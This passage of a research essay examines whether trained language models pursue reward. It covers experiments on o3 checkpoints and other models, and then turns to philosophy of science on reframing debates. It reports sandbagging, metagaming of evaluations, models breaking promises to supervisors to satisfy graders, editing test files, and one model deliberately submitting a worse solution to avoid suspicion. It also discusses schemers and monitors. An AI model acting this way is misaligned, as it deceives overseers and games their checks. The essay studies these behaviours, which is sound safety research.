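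The AI could instead face 100 kinds of task, each with these same numbers. I'll assume that what it learns about satisfying graders carries over completely from one kind to another, while its local skills don't carry over at all. The push toward reward-seeking is then 100 times stronger, and reward-seeking gets 100 times as much practice, but each local skill improves no faster than before. If I follow the equations forward, reward-seeking takes over.

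The essay's main hypothesis is that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more kinds of task it needs to win out, and the relation is nearly linear on a log-log plot. Chan had made a similar argument in words, noting that as tasks multiply, reward is one of the few things every success has in common.

The result depends on untested assumptions. The model sorts every attempt into reward-seeking or not, adds up the effects of different tasks, and assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an AI that is also thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* calls that last assumption probably pretty unrealistic. An AI that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to write the code, so ordinary coding skill surely helps it too.

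One commenter wanted the model to account for the effort of reasoning about reward, since an AI that needs task-specific skills anyway might do better by improving those instead. The commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers well between tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favor many general skills, and the model assumes that reasoning about graders is among the most useful.

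### Fitness-seekers and repeated testing

Reward is only one thing a fitness-seeker might want. An AI could care about the reward for a whole task, or only about the later rewards that determine how strongly training reinforces its current action. When a single reward comes at the end of a task, as is usual for language models, these two AIs behave identically. Mallen thinks the AI with the narrower concern may be safer, because it would be nearly impossible to seize power in one action. He also describes an influence-seeker, which wants to be the AI doing the work after release and will give up reward to achieve this.

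Redwood Research proposes telling these apart with an "honest test". Developers put the AI in an isolated container, give it real control of its own training, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The table shows the expected results for idealized cases and what each AI would do if assigned to monitor a copy of itself.

| Motivation | Takes the reward in an honest test | Reports a copy's attack |
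|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Yes, if it believes the offer | Probably, if developers could recognize the attack |
| Influence-seeker | No, because developers might then not release it | Perhaps not, if a report could end its own deployment |
| Schemer | No, for the same reason | Probably not, if the copy shares its goal |
| Mixture of drives | Depends on its habits | Depends on its habits |

The AI may well suspect that the offer is a trick. Developers could earn its trust by being honest with it over a long period, but they would lose it if they trained the AI against the test, which might also teach the AI not to believe such offers.

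Repeated testing is a form of selection. If developers discard every AI that fails a test and keep training until one passes, they may get an AI with good motives or one that is better at hiding bad ones. Mallen expects that removing visible reward-seekers could leave influence-seekers or schemers. A developer who keeps finding misalignment has to release an AI with known faults, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind competitors.

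Training on recent work may not help either. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues gave a model three policies, each of which answered questions labeled up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions mostly selected the policy that stopped at 2025, and further training on 2026 questions selected the one that stopped at 2026. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. This was nearly inevitable, since none of the policies answered them, but it illustrates how a developer could fix each failure and still face the next one.

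In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a later essay (2026) from Redwood Research, Mallen argues that fitness-seekers are easier to manage than schemers. Developers can often give them what they want without giving up much, their instances don't share a common goal, and they tend to misbehave early enough for someone to notice. They could still do a lot of harm. An AI that cares only about what a grader can check might produce safety research that looks thorough but is wrong, and people might rely on it when they build the next AI. Outsiders could also win such an AI over by offering it reward. A far more capable one might take control from people just to guarantee its score.

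### What the model leaves out, and what it adds

The behavioral selection model treats an AI's motivations as the product of selection. In 2026 Mallen conceded that he should have said more about reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motivations. Reflection was also central to Soares's objection to the diamond story. An AI that cares about reward on its current task may have to decide what that means once no one is scoring it, and its answer could be hard to predict from its training.

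Mallen also compares AIs to people. Natural selection shaped human desires for status and children, but culture explains a great deal of what people now want. He expects culture to similarly shape what AIs want once they can remember more and communicate better. One instance might adopt an ambitious goal by chance and pass it to others through shared notes or memory, so tests at release wouldn't show what the AIs want a month later. If he is right, the causal graph is most useful for AIs that don't yet change much after release.

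The graph by itself adds less to the older dispute over reward than it seems to, because Turner had already pointed out that selection can't separate motives that earn the same reward. It does show his bundle of learned habits and his opponents' reward-seeker as equally good solutions, which makes clear that the two sides disagree mostly about priors. The extensions add more. Influence-seekers were easy to overlook when people argued only about reward and scheming. The honest test separates them from reward-seekers, at least in theory, but not from schemers.

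The hypothesis about varied training can be tested more directly. *Physics of RL* suggests taking a language model for which reasoning about reward is useful, training it to do so occasionally, and then applying reinforcement learning on different numbers of tasks. If reward-seeking needs a smaller head start as the number of tasks grows, that would be some evidence for the toy model. The same experiment could test the most important assumption, that skill at reasoning about reward carries over to new tasks better than local skills do.

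## Experiments on whether trained models pursue reward

To run that experiment, a researcher needs to measure how much a model seeks reward, and watching it work usually isn't enough. If a grader (the program or second model that scores a model's output) accepts all correct code and nothing else, a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader will write the same programs as one whose goal is to help its users.

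A model that cheats when its grader is faulty does not necessarily pursue reward. It may have worked out what the grader accepts, but it may instead have learned a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, which requires no thought about graders.

These models differ in how they would act if they believed something else about the grader. A researcher can try to change that belief while keeping the task the same. Reading the chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they answer, is easier, and researchers tried it first.

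### Reasoning about graders

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. In tabletop games, players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose an action within it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario it has been given. For example, a model under pressure to falsify a log might reason about whether another language model will score its answer for believability.

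The researchers studied checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved partway through training. The checkpoints come from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more capable, before any safety training. Over this stretch, the model remarked more often during alignment tests that it seemed to be in one, with the rate rising from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On difficult engineering tasks the rate stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both the alignment tests and the engineering tasks.

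In the log task, metagaming grew steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. Incentives also mattered. In a quiz, the researchers told the model that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased a lot over the training run. There was no such increase when they told it that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment.

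The model's motive is hard to infer from these passages. It uses "evaluation" and "training environment" more or less interchangeably, and it increasingly refers to whatever is judging it as "watchers", a "scoreboard" or an "aggregator". In one transcript it writes about maximizing its final reward, wanting to pass and caring only about its grade. Metagaming also isn't reliably associated with better or worse behavior. On a survey about seeking power, the model considered more and more possibilities for what might earn reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

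Safety training had uneven effects. Between the last checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming on an impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

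Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures leave out any metagaming that a model doesn't put into words.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of the same o3 checkpoints. The user asks for a number, and stray metadata in the prompt hints that a number breaking the user's instruction would earn reward. The model followed the hint more often as training went on. This happened when the quantity was labeled "score" or "grade", but the model ignored the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply responding to any conspicuous metadata.

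The late checkpoint decoded a hint written in brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes followed the hint after being told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, and after being warned that a person would review its reasoning. In some of those cases it decided the warning was a bluff.

This is better evidence than chain of thought alone because the hint changes what the model does. But the model may also take odd metadata as a clue to what the tester really wants.

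### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported a way to change a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on those beliefs. The grader can be a reward model during training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor after release.

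Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a minor point of coding style. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.
2. A language model writes thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers about a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops. Each party gets about 4,600 documents.
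3. The researchers finetune one copy of the model on these documents. They finetune another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies write code for the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers that have the feature $f$, in this case comprehensions. $G_f$ means the grader wants the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the developer, OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A negative gap would mean the model's answers favor the leadership's preference.

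For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. A style that already appears in 95% of answers can rise by only 5 percentage points, so subtracting raw percentages would make a strong effect look small. In log-odds, a rise from 95% to 99% is about as large as one from 50% to 84%.

The documents describe what the grader and the leadership want but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behavior to copy. The researchers contrasted two parties to address another problem, which they found in early trials with one party at a time. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would support the law, so it switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wanted to please users could take the grader's taste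 as a sign of what users like, unless the documents state that users want the opposite.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, but the beliefs are false and often silly, and a model might not believe a claim in its prompt that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops. A capable model may also suspect a test. When GPT-5.5 saw a grader's and a user's preferences side by side, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the user's style. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A thorough reward-seeker could therefore look loyal to users in every test of this kind.

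*It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), a paper on rewarding misbehavior during reinforcement learning, includes a prompt in which a user called John claims to be a grader on the model's training run who gives low scores to cautious or partial answers. He also asks the model not to report the conversation. Other versions change his name or paraphrase the message, and in one he adds that he is off duty and nobody is scoring the conversation. If a model gives in to John only when he is on duty, it is probably responding to the score rather than to his authority. But a model could still doubt that John is a grader.

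### Testing the method on known cases

Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on models with known motives, because nobody knows in advance what o3 is trying to do. They finetuned one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available parameters, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. They made the training examples by telling the model whom to please, keeping the attempts that did so, and rewriting the reasoning so that it no longer mentioned the instruction.

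On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. For example, the version trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap in the grader's favor when the documents set the grader against users. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

Højmark and colleagues blame that version's training rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and training it to please users did shift it toward users on all four sets of tasks. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. It suggests that the method is better at detecting changes in a model than at showing which party it favors overall.

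A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. The average gap in favor of the grader on comprehensions was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. It was 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood Research had separately formed the impression that its gpt-oss-120b model became reward-seeking faster.

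The documents never mention editing tests, so learning only to edit test files would not explain why a model responds to a grader's preference for comprehensions. Training that rewarded cheating therefore seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general.

The finetuning may also change the model in ways the researchers don't want. After finetuning, Redwood Research's gpt-oss-120b model edited the test file only 2% of the time, no more than the original model did. But it still passed an impossible test more often than the original (39% against 16%), usually by writing a special case into its solution. Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly compare how models responded to unrelated prompts before and after finetuning.

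### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then tested four o3 checkpoints from the same kind of capabilities training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They used three points of style and four parties, adding a made-up European law that they expected the model to care little about. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties in both directions for each point of style. Each copy wrote code for 14 sets of tasks.

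Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or the law. The estimated probability of growth was above 99.9% in each case. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. If later checkpoints simply obeyed any document more readily, those gaps should have grown as well.

The trend was strong on short Python problems but much less clear on other tasks. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the model had moved toward the grader and away from users was only 17%, so it more likely moved the other way. On longer programming exercises, the evidence was weak for every pairing. The researchers don't know why the results varied by task, though models may recall the documents less often in some settings.

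Differences in recall are also the most serious alternative explanation for the overall trend. The late checkpoint mentioned the documents in its reasoning more often than the early one, even when their reasoning was equally long. An early checkpoint equally motivated by the grader would show a smaller gap if it rarely recalled what the documents had taught it.

To test this, Højmark and colleagues looked only at answers in which the model correctly recalled someone's preference. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers met this condition, and on several sets none did. The check makes the memory explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

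Coding style has no moral importance, so the researchers also ran a version about honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The model then receives a programming task that it can finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it won't use that tool.

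| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint notes that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, then considers whether the grader would pass an honest admission. It concludes that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail, so it makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers chose this transcript because it is unusually clear. They found a similar difference between the checkpoints in the log task, where the model avoids penalties by falsifying reports.

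Believing that the grader rewards completion did not make the late checkpoint more dishonest, because it already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the researchers showed it any documents. The opposite belief caused the large change by making it keep its promise. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the starting rate. The researchers suspect that this is because all the documents discuss honesty, which primes the model to consider it.

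That side effect can't easily explain the gap, since both copies read about honesty. The simplest reading is that the late checkpoint normally acts as if finishing the task earns reward, and stops lying when it learns otherwise. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer with a perfect grader, but a problem for everyone else, because the model could stop being honest wherever it thinks nobody is checking for honesty.

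### How far the findings extend

None of these o3 checkpoints had received safety training. In the toy environment, the released o3 followed the reward hint less often than the late checkpoint did, so safety training seems to reduce that behavior. But the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, also a released model, still had a 33-point gap in the grader's favor. The findings give some reason to doubt that release training removes the tendency to seek reward, though they don't show how strong it is in today's commercial models.

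The upward trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. As related evidence from another company, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that awareness of the grader affected what Fable 5 did, though being aware of a grader isn't the same as wanting to please it.

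The method also doesn't show why a model wants to please its grader. A fitness-seeker that values reward for its own sake will follow the grader's preference, and so will a schemer protecting some other goal. A comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argued that the toy environment can help distinguish them, because a schemer would avoid revealing its misalignment, and only a model that is close to wanting reward on the current task would take such obvious bait.

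Someone else replied that the late checkpoint risked little by failing a toy test. Nobody had trained it to appear well behaved yet, and it could reasonably expect that failing wouldn't lead to major retraining. A schemer might also chase reward out of habit, because this works so well in training, without thinking about its long-term goal each time. The same person doubted that this model was pursuing a hidden long-term plan, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. That seems right, but the argument becomes less reassuring as models improve.

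Implanting beliefs may also become harder. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the finetuning failed. A future model might also notice that someone has tampered with its beliefs and hide its preferences.

### Turner's two predictions

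In December 2025, Turner noted a lack of data on models that pursue reward without tampering with it. The July study provides some of that data, but his predictions were about a different property from reward-seeking.

| | Reward optimizer (Turner) | Reward-seeking (Højmark and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | An agent that reliably picks reward without task completion over the reverse | The degree to which beliefs about the grader affect behavior on a given set of tasks |
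| Must the model represent reward or a grader? | No | Yes |
| Does approval from a monitor after release count? | No, only reward | Yes |
| Can the model still do its task honestly? | Yes, until reward and the task conflict | Yes, if it believes the grader rewards that |

A model can be strongly reward-seeking without being a reward optimizer. For instance, it might use whatever quotation marks the grader rewards but refuse to leave a program unfinished, even if doing so would earn a higher score.

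Turner's first prediction is that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He would count it as wrong if a published result showed a system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it picks more reward without task completion over task completion without more reward, more than 70% of the time "across diverse task contexts".
- The behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody told the system to maximize reward or finetuned it on examples of doing so.
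- It "attempts to influence the reward signal itself", for example by rewriting the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The o3 results nearly meet the condition about standard training, because the checkpoints are from a real production run and the documents taught them what the grader rewards without telling them to obey it. The finetuned copies are arguably no longer products of standard training. But the early and late checkpoints went through the same finetuning, so the documents alone don't explain why the late one responded so much more strongly.

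The 70% condition is harder to judge. The 87% figure exceeds it but doesn't fit Turner's test, because the model expected that breaking its promise would bring both reward and a finished task. The reverse setup, in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, fits better. There the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time, which meant giving up the task, so it appears to have chosen reward over task completion.

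But a model that had just read thousands of documents about honesty might have kept its promise for other reasons, and even the early checkpoint kept it 76% of the time. The coding-style choices aren't evidence either way, since the program works with either kind of quotation mark. In broader tests for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts. So the evidence doesn't show a preference above 70% in varied situations.

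The late checkpoint clearly doesn't meet the condition about influencing the reward signal. It deceived its supervisor, but it didn't alter its score or deceive the grader about what it had done. It tried to do what it thought the grader would reward. These results don't overturn the finding of a very low rate of tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*.

Some incidents come closer to showing that models pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues recount that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers in one test, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. That is an attempt to deceive whoever checks the result, but one incident can't establish a reliable preference. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to want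 to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

Turner's second prediction is about what causes reward-seeking. To refute it, a result would have to meet all the conditions above and also show that the model wasn't just playing a role learned from text about clever AIs that pursue reward. For example, researchers could look for the same behavior in a model trained on no text about AI, but none of these studies tried that. The growth in o3's reward-seeking over the run suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to it. But o3 had already been trained on text about reward before the run began, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a role it had learned from that text.

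Both predictions still stand by their own criteria, largely because Turner requires an attempt to influence the reward signal. Much of the practical worry about reward doesn't depend on such an attempt. A model that lies to its supervisor when it expects the grader to reward a finished task is dangerous even if it never tampers with the reward function. Someone who took the 2022 essay to mean that trained models would be mostly indifferent to reward would not have expected the late checkpoint's behavior. The results fit Turner's revised view of pretrained language models much better.

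## How to tell a productive reframing from a relabelling

Two people can agree about everything o3 did in the promise-breaking test and still disagree about whether it "pursues reward", because one takes the phrase to mean being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense and the other takes it to mean only being reward-seeking. Arguments about frames often get stuck like this because a new frame usually brings new words. Philosophers have worked on this problem for much longer than alignment researchers, and some of their tests also apply to alignment.

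### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the tree between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They have nothing left to argue about once they separate two meanings of "going round": passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, which the man does, and being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, which he doesn't.

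Many words are harder to define than "going round", so Chalmers recommends a procedure that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the contested word.
2. Look for a claim in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still dispute, and that would settle at least part of the original argument.
3. If there is one, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

Before answering Shah, Grace checked whether they merely disagreed about the meaning of "goal-directed" and concluded that they didn't. Without the word, defenders of the older argument still think coherence arguments, plus a few other assumptions, imply danger from advanced AI, and Shah still thinks they don't. If "goal-directed" applied to every possible behavior, being goal-directed couldn't be a reason for alarm, since plenty of behavior is harmless.

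Chalmers also suggests using subscripts to separate the senses of a contested word. People who disagree about freedom can write "freedom₁" for the ability to do what one wants and "freedom₂" for being the ultimate origin of one's choices, then see whether they disagree about either. Grace did the same with "goal-directed", adding Shah's first name as a subscript whenever she meant the word in his sense. This lets a reader disagree with her about the effects of coherence without first settling a definition.

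One problem with the method is that the replacement claim may contain another unclear term. A commenter on Grace's essay thought "expected-utility maximizer" was such a term, and compared it to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, and people do die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Chalmers would apply the method again to the new term. That works only while there are other words to restate the claim in. In a language whose only moral word is "good", nobody can restate a moral dispute without it, even though the dispute may be real.

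The result also depends on who is arguing, since the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another. Sometimes the definition of a word matters in itself. If a company promises not to release a model that "pursues reward", someone has to decide which models that covers, just as a court has to decide what counts as murder.

A more basic limitation is that the method detects only disagreement. Two researchers may agree about every known fact while one has a much better vocabulary for discovering new facts.

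### Fruitfulness

*Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Rudolf Carnap, describes how the philosopher wanted to replace vague concepts with more exact ones, a process he called explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, and as simple as the other requirements allow. Above all, it should be fruitful, meaning useful for stating laws or connecting a subject with theories that already work. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish for this reason, although the everyday word "fish" had included them.

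Carnap's work on confirmation shows how a new distinction can do more than tidy up. Scientists say that evidence $E$ confirms a hypothesis $H$, which could mean either of two things:

$$P(H \mid E) > t \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

On the left, the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, meaning that its probability exceeds some threshold $t$. On the right, the evidence makes the hypothesis more likely. If a test result raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 20%, it confirms the disease in the right-hand sense but not in the left-hand sense (with a threshold of 50%). Carl Hempel combined several reasonable-looking principles about confirmation and derived the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Some of his principles concerned one sense and some concerned the other, so the derivation fails if we keep the senses apart.

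Turner tries something similar with the word "loss" in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He would keep it for the physical computation that produces the number and for the mathematical function behind it. Instead of saying that a loss function represents a goal, he would talk about the thinking that developers want and how the loss produces it. He would also distinguish between the kinds of agent that "an agent that cares about low loss" could describe, such as one that wants a low number in the register that stores the loss and one that wants to predict the future perfectly. This last distinction seems fruitful, because only the first gains anything by overwriting the register.

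P. F. Strawson objected that Carnap's method changes the subject by answering a different problem from the one philosophers raised. Carnap replied that many of the original problems existed only because ordinary language is vague, so their disappearance is no loss. An imagined opponent in Turner's essay makes a similar complaint, that Turner is giving up on working out what the AI should do. Turner answers that looking for a good utility function over histories of the universe is only one way to approach that question. He compares that approach to preparing for a hike by examining the set of all physically possible histories in which he goes hiking that night. The set contains information about where he might trip, but it's a strange place to look for it.

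The hiking comparison is good, but it supports Turner only if he has a more convenient place to look. Carnap's test doesn't settle whether he does, because fruitfulness is a matter of degree and depends on what someone wants to do. Carnap didn't think any explication was the correct one. Researchers on both sides may find their own vocabulary more fruitful, especially in the first few years.

### Predictions that rivals don't make

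The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed a stricter standard that judges a series of theories rather than a single one. The series is progressive if each new version predicts more than the last and some of the additional predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. He singled out theorists who use relabelling as a defense, escaping a counterexample by a "linguistic reinterpretation" that leaves their theory predicting less than before.

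One of his examples shows how hard it can be to recognize this at the time. William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's, but careful chemists measured chlorine at 35.5. A defender could answer that their samples weren't really pure chlorine. That sounds like a verbal trick, and it would have been one if nothing had followed from it. But it also gives chemists a reason to look for new ways to separate the gas, and scientists later found that natural chlorine is a mixture. About three quarters of its atoms have a weight near 35 and the rest a weight near 37:

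$$0.75 \times 35 + 0.25 \times 37 = 35.5$$

A prediction also has to be new compared with what rival theories predict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict when and where a comet would return, far more precisely than followers of Descartes or Ptolemy could have. By this standard, predicting that AI systems will sometimes cheat on tests doesn't count in a frame's favor, because nearly everyone in the field expects that.

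Turner set himself a test of this kind in December 2022. He wrote that he would become more pessimistic about studying how loss shapes cognition if, within about a year, he didn't have empirically verified insights "which wouldn't have happened without that frame". So he needed both evidence and a reason to think he couldn't have got it without the chisel view.

Within that year, Turner and his colleagues published the maze study and activation addition. Neither clearly passes, because a researcher who had never thought of loss as a chisel could have done the same experiments on what finished networks contain and how to steer them. The results on inoculation prompting, which fit the chisel view best, came from other people in 2025. Turner's work on recontextualization also came after the deadline.

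The test was still a good one, and most people who propose a new frame don't commit to as much. But nobody can rerun the year without the frame to see which insights would have appeared anyway. Turner added that even if he failed, the chisel view would still govern everything researchers did. Lakatos would have called that claim part of a program's hard core, the central ideas that its members decide to protect. When a prediction fails, they change the assumptions around the core. Protecting Turner's core is harmless, because the claim that gradient updates change a network describes the algorithm. Evidence can still count against his assumptions about which rewards build which values.

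Lakatos wrote that scientists shouldn't eliminate a theory until they have accepted a better one. Turner disagrees, at least about frames, and says he can legitimately call the inner–outer split a bad frame without offering a replacement. Lakatos may not have held his own rule strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he seemed willing to let people give up Marxism, his favorite example of a degenerating program, even with nothing to put in its place. Turner's position is reasonable for a young field, where dropping an old frame may mean giving up few successes.

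A degenerating program can recover, so one year may be too soon to judge it. Lakatos was also thinking about empirical science, and a test that counts only new predictions would miss other kinds of progress. Thornley's criticism of coherence arguments, for example, predicts no experimental result, but if he is right, it removes an argument that people had relied on for years.

### Few-cruxed problems

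Turner quotes at length Quintin Pope's account of when a field needs a new frame. In what Pope calls a "few-cruxed problem", a handful of wrong background assumptions block nearly all progress. His example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a galaxy that ought to contain many civilizations. People proposed that civilizations destroy themselves, or that aliens choose not to contact us. Pope credits *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* with the real answer, that people had been doing the calculation wrong.

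A simplified example shows why relying on the average is a mistake. Suppose the galaxy has 100 billion stars, and the chance that a given star has a civilization is either 1 in 500 million or 1 in a quadrillion, which seem equally likely. The average is about 1 in a billion, which suggests 100 civilizations. But there is a 50% chance that the lower figure is correct and the galaxy is almost certainly empty apart from us. An empty sky is therefore not very surprising, and we don't need a theory that aliens are hiding to explain it.

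Pope concludes that the effort already spent on such a problem is almost no evidence of how hard it is once someone finds the bad assumption. He also thinks the right solution should remove complexity. In alignment, he rejects the assumptions that human values form through a complex process and that developers should try to avoid inner alignment failures. On his account, such a failure is the only process that has ever produced human values. He recommends studying which values result from these failures under different conditions, then arranging a failure that produces good values.

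The Fermi example is persuasive because anyone can redo the calculation without the assumption and see the paradox shrink. Pope's proposal for alignment offers a new research program but no such calculation. He says researchers should try other approaches if his proves impossible "after much exploration", a much looser condition than Turner's year. The idea of a few-cruxed problem is also easy to abuse, because the proponent of any new frame can explain everyone else's lack of progress by saying they share a bad assumption.

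One commenter told Turner that people can see how existing alignment proposals would fail because those proposals are fairly concrete. A new proposal may look more hopeful, the commenter said, only because it's vaguer or because fewer people have tried to break it. Turner thought this was a fair point and said he was waiting for shard theory to hit an obvious problem of the familiar kind.

Turner also said that he didn't want everyone to switch to shard theory. He would rather have readers decide that they should have been more vigilant about received ideas, and then think about alignment for themselves. So he leaves a research plan out of his essay. When the imagined opponent agrees to drop the inner–outer split and asks what comes next, Turner declines to answer for the moment, because even a good proposal might keep others from coming up with their own ideas. This is generous, but it makes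 the essay harder to test, because if readers drop a frame and each think of something different, it's hard to tell whether dropping it helped.

### Descriptions that agree about everything

Some reframings help even though they predict nothing new. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Richard Feynman argued that two theories can make identical predictions and still suggest different ideas to someone trying to go beyond them. He had worked on a version of classical electrodynamics without fields, and its unusual form led him toward a new way of doing quantum mechanics.

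A simpler case comes from school physics. A sled starts at rest and slides without friction down a hill 5 meters high. One way to find its speed at the bottom is to work out the force at every point on the slope and add up the effects. The other is to use energy, which requires only the height $h$ and the strength of gravity $g$:

$$v = \sqrt{2gh} = \sqrt{2 \times 9.8 \times 5} \approx 9.9 \text{ meters per second}$$

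Both methods give the same answer. But someone who uses energy can see at once that the shape of the hill doesn't matter, which may change the problem they try next. Applying Chalmers's method would reveal no dispute between the two descriptions, and Lakatos would count no new predictions. Switching to energy is still more than a relabelling if it changes what people infer or choose to study.

Shah compares the two views of training to Newtonian and quantum mechanics, which are not equivalent theories. Newtonian mechanics is an approximation, and physicists can calculate roughly where it stops working. Similarly, "training optimizes the network for high reward" is shorthand for a long series of updates, each of which changes how the network generalizes. Turner reports that when he explains this to alignment researchers, they rarely reply that they already use the reward description as a shortcut.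 They tend to treat the description in terms of updates as an interesting view that belongs to shard theory, although it describes the standard algorithm. Shah told Turner he would warn such researchers that their abstraction is leaky.

Turner gives an example of what the shorthand "the network is trying to maximize the reward function" can hide. Suppose someone trains a network to play Pac-Man, with positive reward for eating dots and negative reward for hitting ghosts. The programmers could overwrite the reward function after each update and restore it before the next, and the network would turn out exactly the same, because the function affects it only through changes to its parameters. This holds only because the network can't inspect the function. A coding agent that can read files on its own machine might detect that its grader is repeatedly removed, so its training could turn out differently.

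Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the physicist's calculation, so nobody can say in advance when the shorthand about reward will give the wrong answer. It works well enough for chess but fails for inoculation prompting. Until someone finds a general rule, the more detailed description is mainly useful as a warning that the shorthand can fail.

### Simulators

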